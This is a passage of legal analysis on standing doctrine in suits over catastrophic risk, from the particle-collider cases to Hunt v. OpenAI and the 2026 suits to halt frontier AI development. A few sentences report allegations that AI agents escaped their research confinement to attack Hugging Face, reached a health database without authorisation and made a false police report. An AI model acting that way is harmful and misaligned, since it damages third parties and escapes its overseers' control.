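The plaintiffs might have solved part of this problem with better preparation. Treaties protect CERN from lawsuits in Switzerland and France, and a Swiss court dismissed a case against it in 2008 for that reason. But Johnson argues that CERN could be sued in Illinois, because it relied on Fermilab to process some of the collider's data. The plaintiffs would still have needed a cause of action against CERN, and NEPA, which applies only to federal agencies, does not provide one.

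### An unlikely harm and a shared harm

A case like this faces two objections that are easily confused: that the harm is unlikely, and that everyone would suffer it. An unlikely danger may threaten only one household, as when a meteorite might hit a house, and a danger shared by many people may be nearly certain to hurt them, as when their water supply is poisoned. The Ninth Circuit relied only on the harm being unlikely, as the D.C. Circuit had in its first methyl bromide opinion.

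The main authority on the second objection is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Election Com'n v. Akins* (1998). A group of voters wanted to know who funded the American Israel Public Affairs Committee (AIPAC), a lobbying group whose views they often opposed. Federal law requires a "political committee" to report its spending and name anyone who gives it more than $200 a year. The Federal Election Commission decided that AIPAC was not a political committee because electing candidates was not its major purpose, and the voters sued the commission.

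The commission's best argument was that the voters had only a generalized grievance, since every voter lacked the same information. Justice Breyer, writing for six justices, replied that the Court had rejected these complaints when the harm was abstract as well as widely shared, such as harm to the public's interest in seeing the law obeyed. A concrete harm can be an injury in fact however many people suffer it. He gave the example of a mass tort, in which one wrongful act injures many people.

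The voters had a concrete injury because they could not get information that would help them judge candidates and that, as they read the law, AIPAC had to publish. Lawyers call this an informational injury. The three dissenters saw no difference between this case and the 1974 case of the taxpayer who wanted to see the Central Intelligence Agency's spending. Breyer answered that the taxpayer had relied on a general clause of the Constitution, while Congress had passed the election law to protect voters from this kind of harm. The Court sent the case back to the commission without deciding whether AIPAC had to disclose anything.

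*What's Left Standing?* (2007) points out that Stevens later used *Akins* in *Massachusetts v. EPA* to show that climate risks can support standing even though many people share them. Informational injury is narrower, because it depends on a law that requires disclosure. If Congress required the builders of a hazardous machine to publish their safety studies, a person with a use for the studies might be able to sue to get them, but this would not give her a right to stop the machine.

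### Everyone's danger is also each person's

If Wagner was right about the collider, it would kill him and destroy everything he owned. His death would still be a personal injury even if everyone else died too. Scalia's two accident victims with burnt arms and the mass tort example in *Akins* illustrate the same point. A danger to all of humanity can therefore be particularized, provided the plaintiff sues over the threat to her own life and not the threat to humanity.

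Courts may still see the case as a policy dispute, for reasons largely separate from the definition of injury. An order stopping the collider would deprive everyone of its discoveries, so a judge would have to weigh the public's gains against the public's risks. Wagner's case was also entirely about physics, so he had little to tell the judge about himself, unlike a camper at Mineral King.

Politics also seems a natural alternative to suing when everyone is at risk. Breyer accepted in *Akins* that this is a reason not to read a statute as letting everybody sue, though he said it does not settle the constitutional question. But voters may pay little attention to a remote risk, even a very grave one. After the world has ended, they cannot correct their mistake, and nobody can sue for damages.

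### Johnson: examine the scientists, not the physics

Johnson, a law professor at the University of North Dakota, asked how a judge could handle the collider case if it got past the threshold questions. He first had to show that a court can forbid conduct merely because it is too dangerous. His best precedent was a 1946 case in which a railroad sued to stop a Kentucky coal company from removing the pillars of coal that held up a mountainside. A landslide might have hit a passing train. The trial judge thought this very unlikely, but the appeals court ruled for the railroad, writing that a court "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds".

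The precedent is weaker than that sentence suggests. The trial judge had found that the ground would possibly or even probably slip, and the only serious doubt was whether it would hit the railroad. Nobody had made a similar finding about black holes.

A plaintiff can sometimes get a temporary injunction by raising "serious questions" and showing that the balance of hardship tips sharply in her favor. The end of the world outweighs any delay to an experiment, so the injunction depends on whether the questions are serious. Johnson thinks a judge cannot decide that by checking the physics, and that the usual substitutes fail too. Courts prefer testable scientific theories, but the only test that could prove the critics right would destroy the world. Courts also ask whether other scientists accept a theory, but here the plaintiff is challenging the scientists' own judgment.

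Cost-benefit analysis does no better. Judge Richard Posner had estimated the net value of the Long Island collider by subtracting its cost, and the expected loss from human extinction, from the benefits of its research. He assumed a 1 in 1 million chance of extinction over ten years. Johnson changed two of Posner's guesses, the benefits and the value of human life, to others that he found just as reasonable:

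| | Benefits | Cost | Expected loss from extinction | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posner | $2.1 billion | $1.7 billion | $500 trillion ÷ 1 million = $0.5 billion | −$0.1 billion |
| Johnson | $3.0 billion | $1.7 billion | $180 trillion ÷ 1 million = $0.18 billion | +$1.1 billion |

Johnson would instead have the judge estimate how likely the scientists are to be wrong, by looking into four possible sources of error:

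- **The theory.** A new or fast-changing theory deserves less trust. In 1999 physicists said that no accelerator in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. By 2003 they were saying that any black holes would evaporate, and in 2008 they turned to a new argument that relied partly on observations of eight stars.
- **The work.** Careful people make mistakes in calculations and assumptions. A 1954 American bomb test exploded with three times the predicted force because the scientists had overlooked a nuclear reaction.
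- **The group.** Close-knit scientists may talk each other out of their doubts.
- **Their interests.** The authors of the main safety papers on black holes at the collider all had ties to CERN.

He borrows a formula from the philosophers Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg to show why this matters. If *A* means that the safety argument is sound, the chance of a disaster *X* is:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

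Suppose the experts put the risk at 1 in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that their argument is flawed, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster if it is. The total risk is then about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the experts' figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that their argument is flawed.

Johnson recognizes that his method could be abused. If past errors were enough to discredit present science, anyone could halt any experiment, and he warns against letting frivolous objectors control judges. He does not decide whether the collider should be stopped, and he thinks the odds of disaster are very slight.

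Judges know how to ask Johnson's questions, which would expose a safety review written by people with a stake in the result. But a poor safety review doesn't show that a machine is dangerous. A court applying the formula would still need a figure for the chance of disaster if the experts are wrong, and their mistakes don't provide one. He was also writing about injunctions rather than standing. To establish standing, a plaintiff like Wagner would have to persuade a court that serious doubts about a safety assurance amount to a credible threat.

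### Nash: any expected loss is an injury

In *Standing's Expected Value*, Nash (2013) would remove that obstacle by counting any loss with a positive expected value as an injury in fact. If the government destroys an investment that had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being worth $1 million, the owner has lost $100. By the same reasoning, a 1 in 100,000 risk of death is a loss of $60, using the government's figures for the value of a life. A rational person would pay to get rid of that risk, so Nash thinks it makes no sense to call it speculative.

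Nash's test goes further than Sand, who would use expected value to help decide whether a risk is substantial, because it has no minimum. At the $6 million per life implied by the government's figures, a one-in-a-trillion chance that the collider would kill Wagner is an expected loss of about 0.0006 cents, which is still more than zero.

One objection is that judges are bad at this kind of arithmetic. Nash replies that they already estimate risks when they set bail or grant temporary injunctions, and that here they would only have to decide whether the expected loss is above zero. He admits that courts are sometimes reluctant to use probabilities and generally refuse to hear a nuisance claim before the nuisance exists.

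His reply makes the test easy to apply only because almost everyone would pass it. A judge would still have to decide whether a feared disaster has any real chance of happening, which the parties in *Sancho* disputed.

Nash leaves one limit in place, the rule against generalized grievances. He regards it as a rule of judicial restraint that Congress can lift, although *Lujan* treats it as part of Article III. The rule might not stop many of these suits, because death is a concrete harm, and under *Akins* a concrete harm can count even if everyone shares it. If it didn't, Nash's test would give nearly everyone standing to challenge any technology with some chance of killing them, and the main question would be whether any law gave them a claim.

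## Hunt v. OpenAI (2025): an AI safety advocate in federal court

Seventeen years after the collider case, the same court, the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii, dismissed a suit over the dangers of artificial intelligence, *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc.* (2025). Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer and AI safety advocate who lives in Hawaii, wanted the court to keep OpenAI's products out of the state until the company showed that it had comprehensive safety measures. Judge Jill Otake held on September 17 that he lacked standing because she found no imminent injury, no threat to Hunt personally, and no reason to think that the order he wanted would help. Federal courts have been more receptive to people who say that an AI company copied their work or harmed their family.

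### What Hunt asked for

Hunt sued on May 6, 2025, representing himself, and amended his complaint about two weeks later. He described warnings about advanced AI from experts and OpenAI's own leaders, and said the company was building more capable systems while cutting back on safety. One example he gave was an April 2025 decision to remove significant guardrails against misinformation. He thought Congress had done too little, and his own efforts to get a safety law in Hawaii had failed.

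He made five claims, all under Hawaii law:

- public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with rights that the public shares;
- breach of the public trust, a duty in the state constitution to protect natural resources;
- product liability for a defective design;
- product liability for failing to warn people about known risks;
- negligent design.

In Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, Hunt wrote that OpenAI had failed to warn about misinformation and deceptive behavior by its systems. He argued that the company had put commercial interests ahead of safety, and cited internal documents and statements by its former safety researchers.

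A federal court could hear these state-law claims because Hunt and OpenAI are from different states. But federal courts apply federal standing rules even to state-law claims.

Otake rejected the public trust claim for the additional reason that the duty binds the state and its agencies, so Hunt could not use it against a private company. Hunt had relied on a 2024 settlement known as Nāwahine, according to MLex's *OpenAI's motion to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments should be denied* (2025), but in that case young people had sued the state's transportation department over climate change. Hunt replied that government offices in Hawaii use OpenAI's systems, but he had not sued any of those offices, and Otake dismissed this claim for good.

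### "Could", "may" and "potential"

To show that Hunt had alleged only possible harms, Otake quoted eight passages from his complaint and emphasized the words that expressed uncertainty. They included these:

- professional services jobs "could face significant disruption or elimination";
- tourism "faces potential disruption through AI-driven automation";
- AI systems "may misappropriate and misrepresent" Hawaiian cultural knowledge;
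- the Hawaiian language "could face new challenges";
- AI systems "might impact defense-related infrastructure";
- AI systems "have the potential to exacerbate existing inequalities".

Otake applied the "certainly impending" standard from *Clapper* and held that none of these harms met it. She found that the allegations were conclusory and that each harm depended on a long chain of possibilities. She also found the harms too "general or amorphous" to be concrete.

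At this stage a judge accepts the facts in a complaint but not its unsupported conclusions, so Hunt could not have solved this problem by writing "will" instead of "could". Hunt had few facts about how any of these harms would happen. The alfalfa growers could say where farmers were planting the engineered seed and how far bees fly. A comparable complaint about jobs would name an employer, the OpenAI product it planned to use, and the work that product would replace.

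Otake did not mention the looser "substantial risk" standard. Hunt's complaint probably would have failed under that standard too, because a judge cannot tell from the word "could" how likely something is. But the omission might matter to a plaintiff with better evidence. An honest expert has to use words like "could" when describing an uncertain danger. Under the looser standard, she can add an estimate of the odds and argue that they are high enough.

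The ruling on concreteness is less convincing, at least for jobs, because losing a job is plainly a concrete injury. The problem with Hunt's claim was that he had not said whose job he meant.

### A danger to Hawaii, but not to Hunt in particular

Otake wrote that Hunt had not shown how the risks would affect him "differently from how other Hawai‘i residents would be affected". Taken literally, this standard is too strict, because under *Akins* any number of people can share a concrete injury. A plaintiff has to show that the harm will affect her, but not that it will affect her differently from her neighbors.

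The result still seems right, because the allegations that Otake described did not include a threat to Hunt's own job, property or data. Hunt might have been able to allege a threat to his own income, since he is a lawyer and law instructor and had alleged that professional services jobs were at risk. He would then have needed facts showing that clients or schools were likely to replace him with OpenAI's products.

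Hunt relied instead on his "specialized knowledge and expertise" in AI safety and his years of advocacy. Otake rejected this argument under *Sierra Club v. Morton* and cited a 1988 case in which the Ninth Circuit told a man with "computer expertise" that his professional insight was irrelevant. In her view, Hunt had the kind of general policy objection that the Supreme Court found insufficient for standing in the mifepristone case.

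Hunt had argued that Hawaii's supreme court recognizes a particularized injury for people with technical expertise and a long involvement in a public issue. Otake answered that anyone who sues in federal court must meet the stricter federal test. She did not reject his account of Hawaii law.

Hunt therefore seems to have chosen the less favorable court. If he had filed in state court, OpenAI could have tried to move the case to federal court because the company is from another state. But a federal judge who found no standing would ordinarily have had to send it back to state court, as happened in the North Carolina case over credit card receipts.

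### Why OpenAI's rivals mattered

OpenAI argued that an order against it alone would not protect anyone, because other companies also offered AI systems to the public. Hunt had not alleged that their safeguards were better. He replied that OpenAI had an "overwhelming market position" and that, under *Massachusetts v. EPA*, a court can act against one major contributor to a problem even if others remain.

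Otake agreed with OpenAI. She distinguished *Massachusetts* because Congress had given the state, but not Hunt, a procedural right. She discussed causation under the same heading but said almost nothing separate about it.

Judge Staton answered the same point in her *Juliana* dissent, and her answer applies here too because the Supreme Court did not rely on the procedural right when it concluded that lower emissions would help. A plaintiff without such a right can therefore still argue that a partial remedy is enough.

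But that argument is harder to make about chatbots than about cars. If OpenAI left Hawaii, its customers could switch to a rival the same day, and people there might use AI nearly as much as before. Hunt would have had to show that OpenAI's systems were more dangerous than the alternatives, or that many customers would not switch.

Hunt's proposed order had another weakness, which Otake did not discuss. It would have applied only in Hawaii, so someone in California could still have used ChatGPT to write misinformation that people in Hawaii read. The order probably looked more modest than a national one, but it would also have protected Hunt less.

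### What a new complaint could fix

Otake let Hunt amend the other four claims because he "could conceivably" describe an injury that met the test. Judges usually read the complaints of people without lawyers generously, but she said she would not do so for Hunt because he is a lawyer. She gave him until October 8 and warned that if he failed to show standing again, she might not let him amend again.

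Mealey's reported in *Judge Wants OpenAI’s Response To Motion For Restraining Order* (2025) that Hunt filed a new complaint and asked the court to block the use of AI in the state. On October 9 a judge ordered OpenAI to respond. According to Mealey's *OpenAI Says Hawaii Man’s Complaints About AI Not Grounds For Injunction* (2025), the company replied that Hunt was still describing potential future harms and that an order against OpenAI would not prevent them. The legal press appears not to have covered the case after that mid-October reply, so it is unclear whether the new complaint succeeded.

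Hunt could cure the lack of a personal injury only if he actually faced one. A threatened job, or a business losing customers to ChatGPT, would give him a basis for claiming one. More expertise or more years of advocacy would not help him establish standing.

Later events can make a feared harm less speculative. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days in July 2026. Hugging Face could easily show an injury from such an attack. Hunt could cite it as evidence that AI-driven attacks happen, but he would still have to show a threat to something of his own. It would also give little support to the order he wanted, because keeping OpenAI's products out of Hawaii would not have stopped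 agents that were supposed to be confined to the company's research environment.

Hunt could have partly solved the problem with rivals by suing several companies, although Otake said he needed the court's permission to add defendants. But a better complaint could not have given him a procedural right. Congress would have to create one by passing a law that, for example, required a safety study before a model's release and let people at risk enforce that duty.

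Even with standing, Hunt would have faced OpenAI's other defenses. The company argued that nuisance law does not cover "potential and abstract harm" from a lawful product, according to MLex's *OpenAI seeks to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments* (2025). It also relied on the political question doctrine, under which courts leave some disputes to the elected branches. Otake did not decide whether that doctrine applied.

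### Cousart: not a town hall meeting

Otake quoted an earlier decision, *Cousart v. OpenAI* (2024), in which Judge Vince Chhabria of the federal court in San Francisco dismissed a complaint that discussed AI's risks to humanity. Chhabria accepted that AI "may well give rise to grave concerns for society", but told the plaintiffs that they were "in a court of law, not a town hall meeting".

The remark is weak authority on standing, because Chhabria was objecting to the policy grievances in the complaint and the passage Otake quoted does not apply the three-part test. It does suggest that a long account of experts' fears in a complaint can distract a judge from what happened to the plaintiff, though it may interest a legislator.

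### Authors and publishers

Chhabria reached a different result in *Kadrey v. Meta*, where authors said that Meta had copied their books to train its Llama models and removed the copyright information to hide the copying. In March 2025 he held that they had standing to sue over the removal, because copyright infringement is a concrete injury. As in the methyl bromide case, the plaintiffs had standing but lost. Chhabria rejected the removal claim three months later, when he ruled that Meta's training on their books was fair use, a lawful kind of copying.

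Judges in New York disagreed about similar claims against OpenAI. The news sites Raw Story and AlterNet, which had published more than 400,000 articles and columns, sued in February 2024 under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. The act restricts removing details such as an author's name or an article's title from a copyrighted work. The publishers said OpenAI had stripped these details from thousands of articles before training ChatGPT on them.

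Judge Colleen McMahon dismissed the publishers' case against OpenAI in November 2024, finding that they had no standing to seek damages or an injunction, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Raw Story Media, Inc. v. OpenAI, Inc* (2024). For an injunction, they needed to show a substantial risk that ChatGPT would repeat their articles word for word. McMahon thought this unlikely for any particular article because the training data was so large, according to JURIST's *US judge dismisses media outlets’ copyright suit against OpenAI* (2024). She thought their real complaint was that OpenAI had used their work without paying.

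Jed Rakoff, another judge in the same court, let a similar claim by the news site The Intercept proceed. He compared The Intercept's injury to the harm to property that copyright law has long recognized, according to Loeb & Loeb (2025). Raw Story Media later told the court that every other group of plaintiffs in the combined OpenAI litigation had survived a challenge to standing on this claim. The judge then in charge refused to reconsider the dismissal, according to the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World.

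The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, revived the case on December 4, 2026, by two votes to one. Judge Richard Wesley wrote for the majority that OpenAI's alleged method of removing the information involved making unauthorized copies of the articles, which was enough for standing, as Faisal (2026) reports in *US Appeals Court Revives Raw Story's Copyright Case Against OpenAI*. The court told the trial judge to let the publishers amend their complaint (Raw Story, 2026). It did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law, or whether removing the information would be an injury without the copying.

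Judge Dennis Jacobs argued in dissent that the publishers would have suffered the same harm if OpenAI had left the information in place. The causation objection is serious because the statute the publishers relied on concerns removal, not copying. The majority's answer works if OpenAI made an extra copy to remove the information, but it is weaker if OpenAI would have made that copy anyway.

The publishers had a large advantage over Hunt in either case because they could point to something OpenAI had allegedly already done with their own articles and did not have to predict what AI would do to journalism.

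### What Gemini could have read

People who sue over their own data can still lose if they don't know what an AI system did with it. In *Thele v. Google*, two users said that Google had turned on Gemini, its AI model, in Gmail, Chat and Meet without their consent. Judge Noel Wise of the federal court in San Jose dismissed their proposed class action on July 7, 2026, because they had not shown that Gemini harmed them, according to Reuters' *Google defeats consumer lawsuit over Gemini data tracking claims* (2026).

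The users said that Gemini "could have" gathered financial, medical and employment details from their messages. Wise ruled that this was not an injury, because they had not identified any personal data that Gemini accessed or used. They could not get an injunction either, because they could remove any future risk by turning the feature off. Wen, a lawyer whose firm defends technology companies, thinks the principle could apply broadly and require plaintiffs to plausibly allege what an AI tool did, not just what it could do. MLex's *Claims against Google over Gemini AI privacy dismissed by US judge* (2026) reports that the judge let the users amend their complaint.

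Hunt used "could" about the future, which nobody can observe yet, whereas the Gemini users used it about the past. Google may well know what its system read. The users' position was closer to that of the journalists in *Clapper*, who could not find out whether the government was listening. A strict rule in such cases gives a company a reason to keep its records private, though a user might satisfy it by finding a reply or summary from Gemini that used her messages.

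Wise's point about turning the feature off makes sense for a setting in someone's own email account. It would not answer a complaint like Hunt's, because a person who never uses ChatGPT can still be harmed by people who do.

### Harm to one family

Another Hawaii resident sued OpenAI in October 2026, this time in San Francisco federal court. She alleges that ChatGPT collected sensitive information from her children without parental consent (Maxwell, 2026, *Hawaii Mother Sues OpenAI Over Children’s Data*). Like the Gemini users, she will probably have to specify what the system collected, but the data belonged to her own children.

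A death is a much clearer injury. The estate of a man who killed his mother and himself alleges that ChatGPT drove him to it. In April 2026 a federal judge in California let the estate's suit go ahead, according to Law360's *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al* (2025). OpenAI had objected over a related case in state court, and the ruling did not concern standing.

A plaintiff does not always have to wait until someone is hurt. The same day, a state judge in San Francisco ordered OpenAI to keep one man's account locked for about three weeks. His former girlfriend said he had used ChatGPT to harass her and that she was in immediate danger, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). Presumably, he could have switched to another company's chatbot, as OpenAI's customers in Hawaii could have. But she had named the person she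 feared and described what he had already done to her, and she asked the judge to block one account instead of a whole state's access.

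## The 2026 state-court suits to halt frontier AI development

Tamlyn Hunt relied entirely on Hawaii law, but he sued in federal court, so he had to meet the federal standing test. On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits instead asked a state court, the Superior Court in San Francisco, to stop five leading AI developers from building more capable models. Florida and eight other states had already sued OpenAI, and they also want limits on the models it develops. The states do not have to show that they were injured, but the nonprofits must show that they lost money or property, because the California statute they are using requires this of private plaintiffs.

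### Why a state court

The Supreme Court confirmed in *ASARCO v. Kadish* (1989) that Article III does not bind state courts. Arizona had leased state land to mining companies for a flat 5% royalty. Taxpayers and a teachers' association sued in an Arizona court, arguing that the federal law granting Arizona the land required it to charge full value, and that the low royalty cost the schools money. They won in Arizona's supreme court, and the mining companies asked the U.S. Supreme Court to reverse.

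Justice Kennedy wrote that the taxpayers and teachers could not have started the case in federal court, because nobody could tell whether higher royalties would lower their taxes or help the teachers. The Arizona courts could still hear it, even though it depended on federal law. The mining companies could then appeal because the ruling injured them by threatening their leases.

An AI company could be in the same position. If a California court ordered it to stop training new models, the company could appeal through the state courts and then ask the U.S. Supreme Court to review any federal question, such as whether the order violated the First Amendment. The company could do this even though the nonprofits could never have sued in federal court.

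### What the nonprofits want

One of the plaintiffs is Public Citizen, the consumer group that lost the tire case. The others are Heat Initiative, which campaigns for children's safety online, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the Alliance for Secure AI. Their lawyers include Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey. They sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, two OpenAI entities and two SpaceX entities under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), which forbids "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. According to the blog post Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), they call these practices unlawful:

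- recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems;
- developing superintelligence or artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as capable as people at most mental tasks;
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks;
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers;
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

The plaintiffs want an order with two main parts, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). It would bar the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their most capable ones on the day of the complaint, and from letting AI systems autonomously conduct or direct research into more capable systems. People could apparently keep using existing models.

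Much of the evidence comes from the companies. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. It also cites a Google DeepMind paper that discusses harms severe enough to "permanently destroy humanity", and a document Anthropic filed two days before the lawsuit, as it prepared to sell shares to the public. In that document, Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

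The AI executives' warnings could help the nonprofits show that the danger is more than speculation, much as the industry's own statements helped its opponents in *Duke Power*. Amodei's figure is thousands of times higher than the 1 in 129,000 cancer risk in the methyl bromide case. But "really, really badly" is not a specific harm, and his estimate was about AI in general, so a judge could not use it to estimate the danger added by one company's next model.

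The complaint also lists things AI agents have allegedly already done, including the July attack on Hugging Face, unauthorized access to an Australian government health database, and a false report to the Philadelphia police. These incidents are more specific than the executives' predictions, but none of the victims is a plaintiff.

### Lost money or property

Before 2004, anyone could sue under the UCL on behalf of the public. In 1998, for example, California's supreme court let a company called Stop Youth Addiction sue a supermarket chain for selling cigarettes to minors, though the company had not been harmed. Some lawyers exploited the rule to demand settlements from small businesses, such as auto repair shops, over minor violations. In November 2004 voters passed Proposition 64 to stop them. A private plaintiff must now have "suffered injury in fact" and "lost money or property" because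 of the practice being challenged.

California's supreme court explained the new test in *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011). Shoppers had bought locks labeled "Made in U.S.A." and later learned that some of the parts or work came from abroad. The court let them sue because they had paid for locks they would not otherwise have bought. It also called UCL standing "substantially narrower" than federal standing, because lost money is only one of many kinds of injury that federal courts recognize. A camper at Mineral King would have had an injury in fact if the resort spoiled the valley, but she would not necessarily have lost money. The same is true of a person who faces a real risk of being killed by a future AI system.

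The nonprofits sued in a court that Article III does not bind, but under a statute that borrows part of the Article III test. The stated purpose of Proposition 64 was to stop lawyers from suing without a client who met the injury requirement of the U.S. Constitution, and *Kwikset* gave "injury in fact" its federal meaning.

Public Citizen could rely on its members' injuries for standing in federal court, but it cannot do so under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL). In 2009 the state's supreme court held that a union could not sue under the UCL on behalf of its members if the union itself had lost nothing.

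The nonprofits say they lost resources, which they had to divert from other planned work to address the harms that the companies' models threaten, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). EconoTimes reports this claim specifically about Irreplaceable. The claim would probably fail in federal court because, under the mifepristone decision, an organization cannot gain standing by spending money.

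California's supreme court accepted a claim like this in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023). Aetna, a health insurer, had been penalizing doctors who referred patients to providers outside its network. The association, which represents doctors, said its staff had spent 200 to 250 hours investigating the policy and helping doctors respond to it. The court held that diverting paid staff from other work can be a loss of money or property, if:

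- the organization has a genuine mission that it did not invent for the lawsuit;
- the challenged practice threatens that mission;
- the organization spent the money or time responding to the threat;
- the spending was separate from the lawsuit and the preparations for it.

Public Citizen, which has worked on consumer safety since 1971, seems well placed to meet these conditions. If it can show that employees dropped a planned project to help people deal with attacks by AI agents, its claim will closely resemble the medical association's. The Alliance for Secure AI may have more trouble showing a diversion, because it would presumably have been working on AI risk anyway. One plaintiff with standing should be enough for the case to continue, so the companies would have to defeat standing for all four plaintiffs.

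The companies could start by contesting causation. Under the UCL, the plaintiff must have lost money "as a result of" the unlawful practice. If Public Citizen spent staff time on hacking by existing models, that loss would support a claim over hacking, but it did not obviously result from attempts to build a superintelligence. The group could say it was also preparing for what the companies have announced they will build. The companies would then compare it to the journalists in *Clapper*, who spent money because of something that might never happen. The alfalfa growers would be the better comparison if the group can show that the danger is substantial and that its spending was a sensible response.

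The companies could also argue that *Aetna* is out of date. The California court relied on federal decisions that interpreted *Havens* broadly, and the U.S. Supreme Court rejected that interpretation a year later. If "injury in fact" has its federal meaning in the UCL, the UCL may have become narrower too. The nonprofits can answer that voters adopted the federal rule as courts understood it in 2004, and that a trial judge in San Francisco must follow *Aetna* until California's supreme court changes it. The second point should be enough for now, but the companies may do better if the case reaches that court.

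### The trench in the road

To win, the nonprofits also have to show that the practices are unlawful or unfair. They argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Under California law, a nuisance includes anything that injures health or obstructs the free use of property. A nuisance is public if it affects a whole community or a considerable number of people at once. The nonprofits say that the companies endanger public health and interfere with people's use of their own computers.

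A private person usually cannot sue over a public nuisance without a "special injury". An English judge gave the example in 1536 of a trench dug across a highway. Everyone who uses the road suffers the same inconvenience, and it is up to the authorities to deal with it. But a man who falls in with his horse while riding at night can sue for his own injuries. California's Civil Code lets a private person sue over a public nuisance if it is "specially injurious to himself, but not otherwise".

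Courts have traditionally required a private plaintiff suing for public nuisance to show an injury different in kind from the public's, not just a worse case of the same one. This is stricter than the federal standing rule in *Akins*, under which a concrete injury can suffice even if many people share it. Hunt's claims included public nuisance, and Judge Otake came close to describing the traditional rule when she asked how AI would affect him differently from other residents of Hawaii.

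The traditional special-injury rule is hardest to meet for people who fear a catastrophe. If an AI system killed everyone, each person would suffer the same kind of harm, so nobody would have a special injury. Hugging Face could point to an attack on its own computers, much like the rider who fell into the trench. But California courts do not always apply the rule so strictly. In 2009 an appeals court let a five-year-old girl with asthma sue over tobacco smoke in the outdoor areas of her apartment complex, even though other residents breathed it too.

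The nonprofits may be able to avoid the special-injury rule because they are suing under the UCL. A plaintiff can use the UCL to enforce another law even if that law gives private people no right to sue. Stop Youth Addiction did this with the criminal law on selling cigarettes to minors. But California's supreme court said in 1999 that a plaintiff cannot use the UCL to get around a law that bars the claim. The companies can argue that the words "but not otherwise" are such a bar. The nonprofits can reply that those words limit nuisance suits, and that Proposition 64 already keeps uninjured people from using the UCL.

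The nonprofits' reply fits the text better, since the Civil Code provision is about who may bring "an action for a public nuisance". But accepting it would let an organization that had spent a few hundred staff hours sue over a danger to the whole public, even though someone who merely lived with that danger could not.

### What the companies may say

As of November 13, no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled, according to Bot Mutiny. Meta declined to comment on the suit, and the other companies did not immediately answer reporters' questions. In September, Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* had reported lawyers' doubts about whether anyone could sue to prevent an AI catastrophe.

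The companies will probably argue that a judge should not make AI policy. California courts sometimes decline to decide cases under the state's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) for this reason. In 2001 an appeals court refused to rule on how a health insurer shared financial risk with the groups that managed its patients' care, because it did not want to regulate a complicated industry. The companies could also point to California's 2025 law on frontier AI, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents but does not forbid them to build more capable models.

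OpenAI and Anthropic signed a White House agreement on September 29 that asks companies to commission outside safety checks, though EconoTimes notes that it has no mandatory timeline or penalties. Congress may also act now that Democrats have won control of it, according to ABC News. The nonprofits could argue that voluntary promises are no reason for a court not to intervene. The California law would be harder for them to answer, because the legislature considered the same danger and chose a much milder response.

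The companies may also object that an order against developing "more capable" systems can't be enforced, because one model might write better computer code than its predecessor but give worse medical advice. An injunction must clearly tell the defendant what it may not do, so the judge would need a test that both sides could apply, perhaps a list of benchmarks or a limit on the computing power used in training. Such a ban would still be simpler to supervise than the climate plan sought in *Juliana*.

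The nonprofits are in a stronger position than Hunt on two points. The UCL lets a court stop someone who "proposes to engage" in an unlawful practice, so the nonprofits do not have to wait until a company releases a dangerous model. And because they sued five developers together, customers could not get around an order by switching from one of the five to another.

An order against all five companies would also address the competitive pressure that the nonprofits blame for the race to build more capable systems. If the companies agreed to slow down, they could be accused of breaking antitrust law. A separate lawsuit already alleges that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business made an illegal agreement to slow AI development, according to a CBS News report cited by Bot Mutiny. A court order would give the companies a reason to slow down without an agreement. But it would not bind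 developers in China, and the companies will probably argue that it would give those developers the lead.

### Florida and eight other states

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI in June 2026. He accused the company of misrepresenting how safe ChatGPT is and said it had given information to school shooters, offered guidance on self-harm and addicted young users. On September 28 he asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight.

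An OpenAI spokesman responded that the company had paused training its most capable models and would not resume until it had more safeguards. He said OpenAI wanted to work with Florida on policies for "the entire AI industry – not just one company". The pause ended on October 1, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). Claims Journal reported that Florida's motion was still pending in mid-November.

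Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia announced their own suits against OpenAI on October 14. The states coordinated the suits and used the same lawyers, but filed them separately (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). Long passages of the complaints are identical. The states allege that ChatGPT coached people, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. They seek financial penalties and court orders forbidding OpenAI to develop self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values. Press coverage in mid-November mentioned no ruling in any of the eight cases.

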